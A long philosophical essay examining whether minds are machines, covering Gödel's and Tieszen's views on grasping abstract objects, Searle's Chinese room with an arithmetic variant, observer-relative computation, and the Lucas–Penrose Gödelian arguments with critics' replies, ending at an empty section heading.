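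A student who has always used "infinite" loosely might learn that the even numbers can be paired one to one with all the whole numbers. She then has to distinguish having as many members from having the same members, which she had confused. Gödel's own example was set theory, where mathematicians keep finding stronger axioms about how large infinite sets can be. He thought these axioms only spell out what the concept of a set already contains.

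Sieg (2020), in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, replies that Turing was describing a human clerk following rules, not the whole mind. The clerk can recognise only so many symbols at a glance and change only a few at a time. Turing limited the clerk to finitely many states of mind because, with infinitely many, some would be so alike that the clerk would confuse them. *Intuition and Ingenuity* (2022) recounts that he also let the clerk stop work, forget everything and carry on later from a written note. For this purpose the mind is static, and should be, because understanding the number 7 more deeply during a long division would not change the answer.

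This reply seems right. Sieg finds no passage in which Turing claims that mental processes cannot go beyond mechanical ones. In 1948 Turing wrote that an infant's mind must acquire discipline and initiative to become intelligent, and that his universal machine had only the discipline. The task, he said, was to find out what initiative is and try to copy it. Gödel called Turing's definition of a formal system "unquestionably adequate", so he was not rejecting Turing's analysis of rule-following.

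A learning machine also changes over time. Wang suggested that the stages of a mind's development might be related in a computable way, in which case a computer that kept modifying itself could match the mind at every stage. If the computer modified itself by rule, a single Turing machine with a fixed table could simulate it by storing the changing instructions on its tape. So a mind can develop without limit and still be equivalent to a machine. Turing also expected his intelligent machines to interact with their surroundings, so their original program alone would not determine what they learned.

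Gödel therefore needed the stronger claim that the mind develops by a method no program could follow. The logician Stephen Kleene called this idea "pie in the sky", arguing that a procedure must be fully communicable before anyone starts to follow it. *Intuition and Ingenuity* fairly replies that this is a condition on algorithms, while Gödel was asking whether there are effective methods of another kind. But Gödel conceded that he had no well-defined example of one.

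A more interesting disagreement underlies the one about numbers of states. Turing thought that a person could always avoid a more complicated state of mind by writing more symbols on the tape. According to *Intuition and Ingenuity*, Gödel doubted that this holds when the state consists in understanding an abstract concept. Symbols can record the results of such understanding, as when the student writes down her two definitions. The presence argument was meant to settle whether any arrangement of symbols could also be the understanding itself.

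Gödel told Wang that Turing's argument would be valid if there were no mind separate from matter and the brain worked basically like a digital computer. He thought the second assumption very likely but called the first a prejudice of our time, which science might refute by showing that the brain has too few nerve cells to do what the mind does. His view, like Popper's, therefore relied on a mind that is not wholly physical. Sieg (2006), in *On mind & Turing's machines*, doubts that a brain has a fixed program as a particular Turing machine does. He also notes that Gödel's "human mind" seems to be more general than any one person's mind, so it is unclear why a single brain should have to account for it.

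### Constituted platonism

Tieszen wanted to keep abstract objects without committing himself to a separate mental substance, and he called his position *constituted platonism*. Husserl's method was to set aside the question of whether things exist and describe how they come to appear as existing. To *constitute* an object in this sense is to build up its meaning for us as an object, through acts like those of the pupil with her dots. According to Tieszen, we constitute mathematical objects as abstract and non-mental, and we do so for reasons, not at will.

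Holger Leuz, in another review of *After Gödel*, explains this by distinguishing two senses in which something can be independent of the mind. Traditional platonists say that numbers are independent of minds absolutely, and Tieszen thinks nobody can defend that claim. But numbers are independent of the mind in a second sense, because they appear to us but are not up to us. I can imagine a unicorn in any colour I like, whereas a mathematician who hopes to prove a theorem may find a refutation instead.

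This is also Tieszen's answer to Benacerraf's question of how anyone could know about objects that have no effects. The question arises only if there is a gap between the mind and numbers, and there is no gap if numbers are never anything beyond what consciousness can constitute. Kennedy agrees that the problem does not arise on this view, but she says this avoids the problem rather than solving it, and she expects that readers who do not accept Husserl's framework will be unconvinced.

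She also remarks that readers who think in "either/or" terms may doubt whether this is platonism at all, since constituted objects do not exist in the absolute sense. The doubt seems justified. Tieszen can say that we are right to think of numbers as timeless and not made by us, but he also holds that we can never get outside appearances to things in themselves, so he cannot make the claim the platonist intended. Leuz suggests that we could accept both kinds of number, and match those that appear to us with those that exist absolutely, as we match the trees we see with physical trees. But then we would have to explain how we know that they match, which is Benacerraf's question again.

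Moving to constituted platonism does little to help the presence argument. If consciousness constitutes numbers, that would explain why grasping them should involve consciousness. But steps 1 and 2 describe an independent thing that could reach the physical world only through a mind, and under constituted platonism numbers are not like that.

Tieszen also calls it a "scandal" that philosophers of mind paid so little attention to mathematical knowledge in the twentieth century. He has a point, because a theory that explains what a belief is about by what caused it may work for beliefs about zebras, but it doesn't obviously explain beliefs about the number 97. Kennedy likes his bluntness but warns that some readers will find his attack on behaviourists, functionalists and neuroscientific reductionists overly polemical, with too little discussion of the research it dismisses.

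### Whether a machine could have such acts

Tieszen's main argument that handling signs is not enough for mathematics starts from David Hilbert's programme of the 1920s. Hilbert hoped to show that mathematics is consistent by reasoning only about finite strings of signs, which people can survey without considering what they mean. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a theory restricted to such reasoning cannot prove even its own consistency. Yet mathematicians have proved that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, in one case by using induction along an ordering longer than the sequence of natural numbers. Tieszen infers that the people who found such proofs must have been conscious of abstract objects, because attending to concrete signs would not have been enough.

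The argument counts against Hilbert's original programme, but it is harder to use against computers. A logician can formalize the longer induction in a stronger system, and a computer can then check the consistency proof line by line. Tieszen concedes that a strong formal system is just as concrete on paper as a weak one, but argues that people accept the strong system's axioms because of what the axioms mean. That may be true, but it does not show that a machine could never accept an axiom for the same reason.

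Tieszen's chapter in Smith and Thomasson expressly leaves aside whether minds are machines, but he does say that Gödel was on the right track in connecting the grasp of abstract objects with mental processes that are not computational. He is more critical of Roger Penrose. As Tieszen (2005) explains in *Penrose on Minds and Machines*, Penrose thinks that consciousness is a function of the brain but that computation cannot fully account for it. Tieszen objects that Penrose goes straight from mathematical knowledge to the physics of the brain without ever describing consciousness of abstract objects. This criticism is fair, because how a brain process could be about the number 97 is no less puzzling if the process is non-computable.

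Tieszen goes further in his 2008 paper. He writes that if human minds can know about ideal objects by categorial intuition, they are not Turing machines. This inference needs the premise that no Turing machine could have categorial intuition. In support, he suggests that one can manipulate signs mechanically without needing to know what they mean. But it does not follow that whatever manipulates signs mechanically fails to know what they mean. Turing's clerk does not need to understand the rules of long division to follow them, but may still understand them.

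Tieszen's remarks about the brain make the premise harder to defend. He says that neurochemical activity is not about anything, and that looking for meanings there is a mistake because neuroscience is the wrong level for describing a mind. Someone who thinks machines can understand can say the same about voltages and strings of symbols, so Tieszen, like anyone who defends step 4, needs to explain why brains are different.

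Programs can do things that resemble the acts Husserl describes. A theorem-proving program can hold a conjecture as a goal before it has a proof, then find a proof or a counterexample. It can ignore irrelevant features of a problem, or replace a particular number with a variable and check whether the result still holds. The dependence on meaning also has a counterpart, since a database can record that the 25th prime is odd without recording that the largest prime below 100 is odd. A follower of Husserl will say that these only look like the acts from outside, because nothing *seems* to the program to be fulfilled or frustrated. Perhaps nothing does, but Husserl was describing the acts of beings he already took to be conscious, and his description gives no test for deciding what else is conscious.

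In another chapter of Smith and Thomasson, Wayne Martin suggests that Husserl may be closer to the functionalists than he seems. On Martin's reading, a conscious state is about something because of its place in a network of states subject to a demand for consistency, not because of what caused it. A functionalist could accept much of this. But Husserl's demand is one that thoughts *ought* to meet, and a program that removes contradictions because somebody built it that way may not be subject to any such demand. Popper's faulty computer raised the same difficulty for brains as well as computers.

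Gödel had asked whether one could identify an intellectual ability that provably no Turing machine could have. Leuz expected a phenomenologist to say something more definite about this than Tieszen does in his book, where he names no such ability. Tieszen also allows that consciousness of abstract objects may have some kind of naturalistic explanation, and he gives no reason why such an explanation should apply only to brains.

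## Searle's argument that running a program is not understanding

John Searle gave a reason for treating brains and computers differently that does not rely on abstract objects or a non-physical mind. His target was programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. A program of this kind could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story never says so. Searle called the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands such a story *strong AI*. He accepted *weak AI*, the view that computers are just useful tools for studying the mind.

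Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first, and then a third, with rules for which characters to hand back. He recognises the characters only by their shapes. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call what he hands back answers. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the rules become so good, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

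By 1984 he had turned this into an argument with three premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out:

1. Programs are purely formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax does not constitute semantics and is not sufficient for it.
4. So programs by themselves do not constitute minds and are not sufficient for them.

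The room is meant to support the third premise. David Chalmers parodied the argument by noting that recipes are also syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe would seem not to be sufficient for making a cake. The parody works because a recipe is text while baking is a physical process, and a program differs from a computer running it in the same way.

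Searle replied that, according to strong AI, only the program matters for understanding. Any physical property that only some machines have is therefore irrelevant, because the same program could run on a machine without it. But every machine that runs the program must share a certain pattern of causes and effects, and a functionalist can say that understanding depends on this pattern. To rule that out, Searle needs examples of things that have the pattern but clearly do not understand.

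### The same room with numerals

Searle mentions arithmetic only in passing. He says that a computer that prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" has no idea that the numeral means 4, or that it means anything. It is easy to build a room for this case. Suppose a woman has a rule-book for ten unfamiliar marks, which are in fact digits. With letters standing in for the marks, she receives this card:

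```
H R
B T
```

She starts on the right. The book has a table with an entry for every pair of marks, and the entry for R and T is "write B, and put J at the top of the next column". In that column, H and B give S, and S and J give R, so she hands back a card with R B on it. The people outside read this as 47 plus 25 equals 72. She can do this with numbers of any length and always gets the right answer, but she doesn't know that she is adding.

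A patient person could work out from the book alone what the marks stand for, although this seems as clear a case as Searle's. One mark leaves every other mark unchanged, so it is probably zero. J is the only mark she ever carries, so it is probably one. J and J give B, so B is two, and so on. It is hard to see how anyone could work out the Chinese word for "hamburger" this way. Searle could fairly reply that she succeeds only because she already knows how to add, and a computer does not start with that knowledge. Still, the rules contain enough for somebody who has the idea of addition to identify it.

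Ordinary arithmetic also often consists of handling signs. Few people think about quantities when they add up a long column. They remember that seven and five make twelve, write the 2 and carry the 1. The woman's method therefore can't show that she doesn't understand. But unlike her, a schoolchild can also explain why she carries the 1, see at once that 47 and 25 can't make 702, or put out the right number of chairs. A longer rule-book could cover the explanations and the estimates, and Searle would say that these were just more rules. But then the woman's answers wouldn't distinguish her from the child, and the case that she doesn't understand would rest on her own report that the marks mean nothing to her.

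The woman may also be the wrong candidate for understanding. In *Turing Machines and Semantic Symbol Processing*, Yee contrasts a calculator that can only add with a general-purpose computer running a calculator program. Adding is built into the calculator, but the computer would follow any other program just as readily. Yee says that, strictly speaking, the computer cannot add. The woman is like the general-purpose computer, so her ignorance shows at most that a follower of arbitrary instructions need not understand what the instructions achieve. But Searle thought his desk adding machine understood nothing either, and the philosopher Fred Dretske held that such machines don't even add, because people add, using the machines. Yee has identified a candidate for understanding other than the woman, but he acknowledges that showing it understands takes a further argument.

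### Whether the whole system understands

According to the *systems reply*, the man in the room is only part of a system, and the whole system of man, rule-book and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese. Similarly, if the woman learned her table by heart, she could do sums in two notations but would know what the sums were about in only one.

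This answer assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no system inside that person does. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) repeats the common objection that the man's lack of understanding implies nothing about the system's. Some critics go further and say that running the program may create a new subject, distinct from the man (the *virtual mind reply*). In an unrestricted conversation, someone would eventually ask in Chinese about the speaker's height or breakfast. The answers would not be true of Searle, and his memories and opinions would play no part in producing them. The reply is less persuasive for arithmetic, because the right answer to a sum is the same whoever gives it, so a list of correct sums does not suggest a second person.

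In *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, Bishop (2020) defends Searle by imagining that someone passes a Chinese joke into the room. Searle might hand back a suitable response, but he would not get the joke or feel like laughing. The closest mathematical equivalent to getting a joke is seeing why a proof works. If the woman handed out the proof that there is no largest prime, written in marks she could not read, she would not see why the remainder has to be one. But supporters of the systems reply already accept this, since they attribute understanding to the whole system rather than to her.

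Searle complained that defenders of the systems reply simply insist that the system understands. He was right that they had not shown this, but he had not shown that running a program could never be enough for understanding, as he had set out to do. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* suggests treating the room as a challenge to explain how a system could understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols does not, which seems the best way to take it. The same challenge arises for brains since, as Paul and Patricia Churchland pointed out, no single neuron understands English.

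### What a robot's camera could reach

Another reply is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that its word for "hamburger" has some connection with hamburgers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the reasoning with the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's analogy of trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every word is defined only by other words, so at some point the symbols have to connect with something outside the language.

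Searle first pointed out that the robot reply gives up the claim that handling symbols is enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more symbols, and some of the symbols he hands out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know where the symbols come from or what they do. Jerry Fodor agreed that running a program was not enough, but thought Searle had shown only that a man shuffling symbols is the wrong kind of link between a robot and the world. Another kind might be right, since people can think about objects such as hamburgers even though their eyes send the brain only nerve impulses.

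However, a camera cannot detect numbers. A robot in the woman's place could learn to produce one mark when it saw three apples and another when it saw four, which would give the marks a use. But three apples are not the number three, and the robot will never encounter an infinite set or a prime with more than 10<sup>100</sup> digits. If a sign must be causally connected to what it is about, the robot's numerals are not about numbers.

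By that standard, the pupil's numerals aren't about numbers either, because her eyes have no more causal contact with numbers than the camera does. If her numerals are about numbers anyway, something other than a causal link must make them so, and the lack of one cannot be what disqualifies a machine. A defender of the presence argument will say that she consciously grasps the numbers. Functionalists will point to how she uses the signs and how the signs relate to one another. Searle's room does not help to decide between these answers, because although we can say what the man is missing when he doesn't understand the word for "hamburger", what the woman is missing depends on what it is to understand a numeral.

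### A brain made of pipes

Searle also considered a program that simulates the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replaced the rule-book with a huge set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse, and imagined himself opening and closing the valves. He found it absurd to say that he and the pipes together understood Chinese. He thought the simulation copies only the formal pattern of the firings, not the brain's power to produce intentional states.

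The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument here no longer depends much on the man's failure to understand, since he is only turning taps. It depends instead on our feeling that plumbing can't understand anything. Leibniz appealed to a similar feeling when he imagined walking around inside a thinking machine the size of a mill and seeing only parts pushing one another. But someone walking around inside an enlarged brain would not see any understanding either. The Churchlands compared Searle to a person who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic waves.

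Gradual replacement is a harder case for Searle. Suppose surgeons replace the pupil's neurons one at a time with chips that affect their neighbours exactly as the old neurons did. She goes on factorising numbers and explaining why the remainder is one. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thought that, on Searle's view, someone in her position would keep talking as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it. This is hard to believe, because neither she nor anyone else would ever have reason to remark on the change. Searle could say instead that the chips must have the brain's causal powers. But the chips may be running programs, so he would then have to say what, other than their programs, gives them these powers.

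### Language models

In 2001, one critic dismissed Searle's Chinese room as science fiction because no program could converse like a person. Language models have made that objection obsolete. Their performance alone cannot undermine Searle's argument, however, because he assumed from the start that the program's answers would be perfect. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* nevertheless claims that language models "fatally" undermine it.

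Language models work differently from Schank's programs, whose rules people wrote by hand. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training on text. Still, with enough paper and time, a person could do the model's calculations by hand. That person would understand every multiplication but not the Chinese. So Searle's thought experiment applies to language models too, and the same replies to it are available.

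Newer thought experiments are about learning from text alone. In Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *octopus test*, from 2020, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands, learns the patterns in their messages, and starts replying in place of one of them. It has never seen the things they write about. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, whatever its size. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) also counts the National Library of Thailand among the descendants of Searle's room. In this thought experiment, one tries to learn Thai from nothing but Thai books. Most of the library seems hopeless, but the arithmetic books would probably make sense first, for the same reason that the woman could decode her marks. A reader who already knows arithmetic would recognise the addition tables. The octopus might not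 know any arithmetic, so this does not show that it could learn what numbers are. It does suggest that a missing link to the world matters less in arithmetic than elsewhere.

Asking a model whether it understands does not settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT replied that it understood English and explained the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger". It then agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. Its training text presumably included a lot about Searle, so it could have produced either answer whether or not it understood anything.

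Some people have come close to claiming that theorem provers understand their formulae, although Landgrebe and Smith, who apply Searle's argument to language models, know of nobody who has suggested it. Searle reports that Newell and Simon, who wrote the Logic Theorist, claimed that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as people. In 2002 Simon and a co-author argued that several existing programs understood, and that understanding is easier to establish in a machine than in a person because we can see how the machine works.

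### Whether computation depends on an observer

In the Chinese Room argument, Searle assumed that a computer at least has a syntax. Ten years later, he decided that this conceded too much. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, Searle (1990) argued that syntax is not a physical feature of anything. Engineers may let four volts count as 0 and seven volts as 1, but nothing in the physics requires it. People could build the same computer from cats, mice and cheese, because it only needs states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s. A carburettor can be made of different metals, but nobody would make one from pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect.

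Searle concluded that anything can count as a computer. He said that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's structure. He thought his second conclusion was more important: a thing is a computer only relative to someone who interprets it as one. Suppose a machine multiplies six by eight by repeated addition, does the additions in binary, and at the lowest level only writes and erases 0s and 1s. Some philosophers think this explains multiplication without assuming any intelligence at the lowest level. Searle asked what makes that level consist of 0s and 1s, when physically there are only voltages.

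If Searle is right, step 4 of the presence argument should not mention formal features, because they do nothing and only the physics determines what a computer does. Landgrebe and Smith credit Searle with the insight that a machine's syntactic operations are independent of any observer, but in 1990 he argued that they depend on one.

Bishop uses a car's milometer to show how easily one thing can be labelled as another. Turing described a machine that cycles through three states. A milometer can do the same if we call 000000 the first state, 000001 the second, 000002 the third, 000003 the first again, and so on. Bishop argues that over a limited period, and for a known input, we can match the states of any physical system with those of any computation in this way. If going through those states were enough for experience, experience would be everywhere, which he considers absurd.

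Chalmers, Ned Block and John Haugeland reply that a system implements a program only if its causal structure would also have produced the right states in cases that did not occur. Six readings of the milometer could be labelled as the stages of adding 47 and 25. But if the question had been 48 and 25, the milometer would have shown the same readings, whereas the woman would have handed back the marks for 73. The wall fails this test too. Searle accepted that a tighter definition of computation, one that included causal relations among a program's states, could probably exclude the wall, but he thought this did not help because somebody would still have to assign the computational roles.

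Whether a system understands something can depend on what it would have done in other cases. A child who has memorised that 47 and 25 make 72, but can do no other sums, does not understand addition. It may seem odd that what a system would have done in other cases could also affect what it is experiencing now, so the reply seems stronger for mathematical understanding than for consciousness.

The argument has returned in the debate over whether AI systems could be conscious. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, calls computation a "mapmaker-dependent description", meaning that a conscious agent must first divide continuous physical changes into a finite set of symbols. In his example, one sequence of voltages can be read as Beethoven's Fifth or as stock-market prices. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept that the labels depend on an observer but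 deny that the causal relations do. Engineers decide which voltages count as 1, but once they have built the circuit, whether a voltage opens the next gate does not depend on what anyone calls it. Ma and Kanai think that if consciousness is computational, it must depend on the causal organisation that stays the same however people label it.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) replies that even the best computational description is only a description, and that how well it fits a mechanism is not a property of the mechanism. But the same is true of describing the heart as a pump, and hearts pumped blood before anyone described them. Ma and Kanai seem to have the stronger argument.

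Ma and Kanai's answer is less helpful for mathematics. A gate whose output is high only when both its inputs are high computes "and" if high counts as 1. If low counts as 1, the same gate computes "or", because its output is then 1 whenever either input is 1. The gate's causal organisation is the same in both cases. This may not matter for consciousness, since Ma and Kanai look only for what survives relabelling, but something besides that organisation would have to settle whether a machine is thinking about "and" or about "or".

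### What brains have, according to Searle

Searle thought that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think, and that Martians might think with a different chemistry, so he did not restrict understanding to living things. When critics suggested that engineers might one day build devices with whatever causal powers the brain has, he did not object, but replied that this was no longer the claim that running a program is enough for understanding. Lerchner similarly denies that his argument relies on biology, and says that a conscious machine would owe its consciousness to its physical constitution.

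Searle held that intentionality is a biological product, like milk or the sugar that plants make by photosynthesis. A computer simulation of lactation doesn't produce milk, and he saw no reason to expect a simulation of thinking to produce thoughts. He also accused strong AI of a kind of dualism, because it implies that the mind could exist apart from any particular sort of matter. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) replies that the comparison doesn't settle which causal organisation a running machine really has. If consciousness comes from causal organisation, a machine with the right organisation would be conscious whatever it was made of.

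Searle's argument does not rely on platonism. Its premises do not mention abstract objects, and his usual examples are beliefs about rain and hamburgers, so someone who thinks there are no numbers could accept the whole argument. This makes his position easier to defend than Popper's or Gödel's, since he doesn't need a mind that is more than physical. It also means that he cannot supply the presence argument's claim that abstract objects affect us only when they are present to consciousness. He later held that intentional states must at least be capable of becoming conscious, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the original room argument does not directly support his later conclusions about consciousness.

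Searle never said which of the brain's causal powers produce intentionality, and regarded that as a question for science. Margaret Boden objected that, as far as we understand the brain, we understand it through the information its cells carry, and that their chemistry matters because it lets them carry that information. If she is right, other materials might serve as well.

Searle's comparison with milk also leaves him with the same puzzle as Penrose. Tracing all the chemistry explains how a body makes milk, but doing the same for a thought would not explain why it is about 97 and not some other number.

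## Lucas and Penrose on truths that no program can prove

Searle assumed for the sake of argument that a program could get every answer right. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematician Roger Penrose deny that any program could, at least in mathematics. They argue from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that for every program there is a truth about numbers that people can see but the program cannot prove. If they are right, brains can do something that computers cannot, which would give a defender of the presence argument a reason to treat the two differently.

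Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system F with enough arithmetic cannot prove some arithmetical truth. He gave every formula and every proof a number, so that a sentence about numbers could also be a sentence about what F proves. One such sentence, G, amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". Suppose F did prove G. Checking a proof takes only simple arithmetic, which F can do, so F would also prove that it had proved G. That contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, then, it does not prove G. This is what G states, so G is true.

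F can reproduce this reasoning and prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which it can't. This gives Gödel's second theorem, that no such system can prove its own consistency.

### A computation that never stops

Penrose prefers a version of the argument about computer programs, which comes from Turing. Some programs run for ever. For example, suppose a program takes a number *n*, tries 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops when it finds a number whose square is *n*. It stops at 3 if *n* is 9, but never stops if *n* is 10. A person can see this without waiting, because 3 squared is less than 10, 4 squared is more than 10, and later squares are bigger still.

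Now list all the programs that take a single number, and write C<sub>q</sub>(n) for the *q*th program running on the number *n*. Suppose that a procedure A contains every method mathematicians have for establishing that a computation never stops. Given *q* and *n*, A works on the question and halts only if it has established that C<sub>q</sub>(n) never stops. The proof then goes as follows:

1. A is sound. So if A(q, n) halts, C<sub>q</sub>(n) never stops.
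2. Let *q* be the same number as *n*. If A(n, n) halts, C<sub>n</sub>(n) never stops.
3. A(n, n) is a computation on the single number *n*, so it is somewhere on the list. Say it is the *k*th program, so that A(n, n) is C<sub>k</sub>(n).
4. Let *n* be *k*. Then A(k, k) and C<sub>k</sub>(k) are the same computation.
5. By line 2, if A(k, k) halts, C<sub>k</sub>(k) never stops. By line 4, this means that if C<sub>k</sub>(k) stops, it never stops.
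6. So C<sub>k</sub>(k) never stops.
7. A(k, k) is the same computation, so it never halts either, and A never establishes line 6.

Anyone who trusts A has now established something that A cannot. In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, the logician Feferman sums up the result by saying that if A is sound, it is incomplete. He found many technical slips in the chapters on Gödel in Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), but he did not think that the slips alone undermined Penrose's case.

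One of Penrose's slips was to write that a consistent system stays consistent when its Gödel sentence is added as an axiom. Feferman's counterexample starts from the usual axioms of arithmetic, known as Peano arithmetic, and adds the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". The resulting system is consistent, because Peano arithmetic cannot refute the new axiom. But adding the true statement that this enlarged system is consistent produces a contradiction, because that statement implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent too. A consistent system can therefore prove falsehoods, so knowing that a system is consistent is not enough reason to trust what it proves.

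### Lucas's argument and Turing's reply

A machine has finitely many parts, so it can perform only finitely many kinds of operation and start from finitely many assumptions. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), Lucas proposes writing these down as rules and axioms, so that whatever the machine can produce as true is a theorem of the resulting formal system. If the system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true. Lucas says that any rational being who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true, and concludes that no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

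An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but this would make a second machine with its own Gödel sentence. They could also build in a rule for adding Gödel sentences for ever, but the rule would have a finite description, so Gödel's method would also work on the system that includes it. Lucas concludes that "the mind always has the last word".

Turing had already considered this argument in 1950 and called it the mathematical objection. As Lucas quotes him, he replied that people make mistakes too, and that a person who catches out a machine has scored a "petty triumph" over that one machine and could not triumph over all machines simultaneously. Lucas answered that the question is whether minds and machines are the same, not which are superior. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist names a machine and Lucas has to find one thing that it can't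 do. Lucas is right that he can use a different sentence against each machine, just as one can show that there is no largest number by finding a larger one for each number. But he has to win every round, including those against machines far too complicated for him to understand, and Turing's point about human error gives some reason to doubt that he would.

Penrose's first argument draws a more careful conclusion from the halting proof, that mathematicians do not rely on any "knowably sound" algorithm. A mechanist can accept this and say that the algorithm is not perfectly sound, or that it is sound but we can't know that it is. Penrose (2012), in *Foreword to A Computable Universe*, summarises his answers to three objections: that mathematicians make errors, that the algorithm would be too complicated for anyone to find its Gödel sentence, and that we don't know what the algorithm is. He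 dismisses the second objection because Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes also covers primes that nobody could ever write down. He takes the third more seriously and says that it was Gödel's own reservation. He answers that natural selection could not have given us such an algorithm, and illustrates this with a theorem that Reuben Goodstein published in 1944.

### Goodstein's theorem

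The number 3 in powers of 2 is 2 + 1. Changing the 2 into a 3 and subtracting 1 gives 3 again. In powers of 3, this is 3 itself, and changing it into a 4 and subtracting 1 gives 3 once more. The next step changes every 4 into a 5, but 3 is less than 4, so there is nothing to change and subtracting 1 gives 2. The sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0.

Starting from 4 gives a very different result. Four is 2², and because the rule applies to exponents as well, the next number is 3³ − 1, or 26. Then come 41, 60 and 83, and the sequence keeps growing for an extremely long time. Goodstein proved that every sequence of this kind nevertheless reaches 0. The number of steps this sequence takes has more than a hundred million digits.

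The proof uses an infinite number, ω, which is larger than every whole number. Replacing the current base with ω at each stage turns the sequence that starts from 3 into ω + 1, ω, 3, 2, 1, 0. Changing the base now has no effect, because it is always ω, and subtracting 1 always produces something smaller. Infinite numbers of this sort cannot keep getting smaller forever, so the sequence must end.

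In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. Penrose says people can readily see that the theorem is true. He thinks it would be "a total mystery" how evolution could have produced an algorithm capable of this, because such an algorithm would have been useless to our ancestors.

But stronger formal systems do prove Goodstein's theorem. The argument with ω is an ordinary proof in set theory, and a program that listed the theorems of set theory would eventually print the result. The example therefore shows only that people can prove a theorem that Peano arithmetic cannot. Penrose also thinks that natural selection favoured conscious understanding because it was useful in general, and that mathematical ability came with it. This point is weaker than it looks, because a mechanist can say the same about a general ability to learn and reason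 by computation, and neither account requires that our ancestors had any interest in Goodstein sequences.

### Whether we can see that a system is consistent

Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional as well as we can. To go further than F, a person must know that F is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that we should expect to be in exactly this position if we were a sound formal system ourselves. We could prove the conditional about ourselves but not our own consistency.

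Nearly everyone is confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent. In *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, Raatikainen suggests that such familiar examples have misled people, because textbooks usually explain Gödel's theorem with a weak system whose axioms are obviously true. People are less confident about stronger systems. For set theory with axioms about enormous infinite sets, the main evidence of consistency may be that nobody has found a contradiction yet.

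Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives an example that shows how much Lucas assumes. It adds the Riemann hypothesis to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain search never succeeds. If the hypothesis were false, the search would succeed after finitely many steps, Peano arithmetic could prove this by carrying them out, and the new system would be inconsistent. If the hypothesis is true, the system is consistent. So knowing whether the system is consistent requires knowing whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, which nobody knew when Koellner wrote.

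Someone who could always tell whether a system was consistent could settle every question of this form. Turing called an imaginary device with this power an *oracle* and proved that no program could replace it. Raatikainen sees no reason to believe that people have such a power. Koellner objects that Lucas cannot assume that they do, because that assumption already contains the conclusion that people are not machines. This objection seems decisive against the claim that we can outdo every consistent machine.

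Penrose tried to avoid the problem by arguing that we could see that F was sound by inspecting it. Its axioms would have to be truths we can see, and its rules could not be ones we find "fundamentally dubious", since we would be using them ourselves. Chalmers replies that F might be a simulation of a whole brain that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no", rather than anything like a list of axioms and rules. Some set of axioms and rules would have the same consequences, but a single rule might be about as complicated as the brain.

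Suppose that neuroscientists give the pupil who learned about primes a complete description of her brain, with rules for calculating what it will do next. Maudlin (1995), in *Between The Motion And The Act*, imagines doing this with Penrose's brain, and notes that Penrose could not read the description in his lifetime. The description would start from the positions of particles, not from mathematical axioms, so reading it would not show whether the brain's mathematical beliefs were true. The pupil could still trust it because she trusted the neuroscientists and her own reasoning. Gödel's theorem does not rule this out, because it limits what a system can prove from its own axioms, not what someone can learn by examining a brain.

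Lucas maintained that a mind can step outside a system and give an informal argument for its consistency. Raatikainen replies that if the informal argument is less than certain, a machine might also accept it. If it is certain but nobody could ever formalise it, Lucas would need to show that people have proofs no formal system can capture.

### Mathematicians' mistakes

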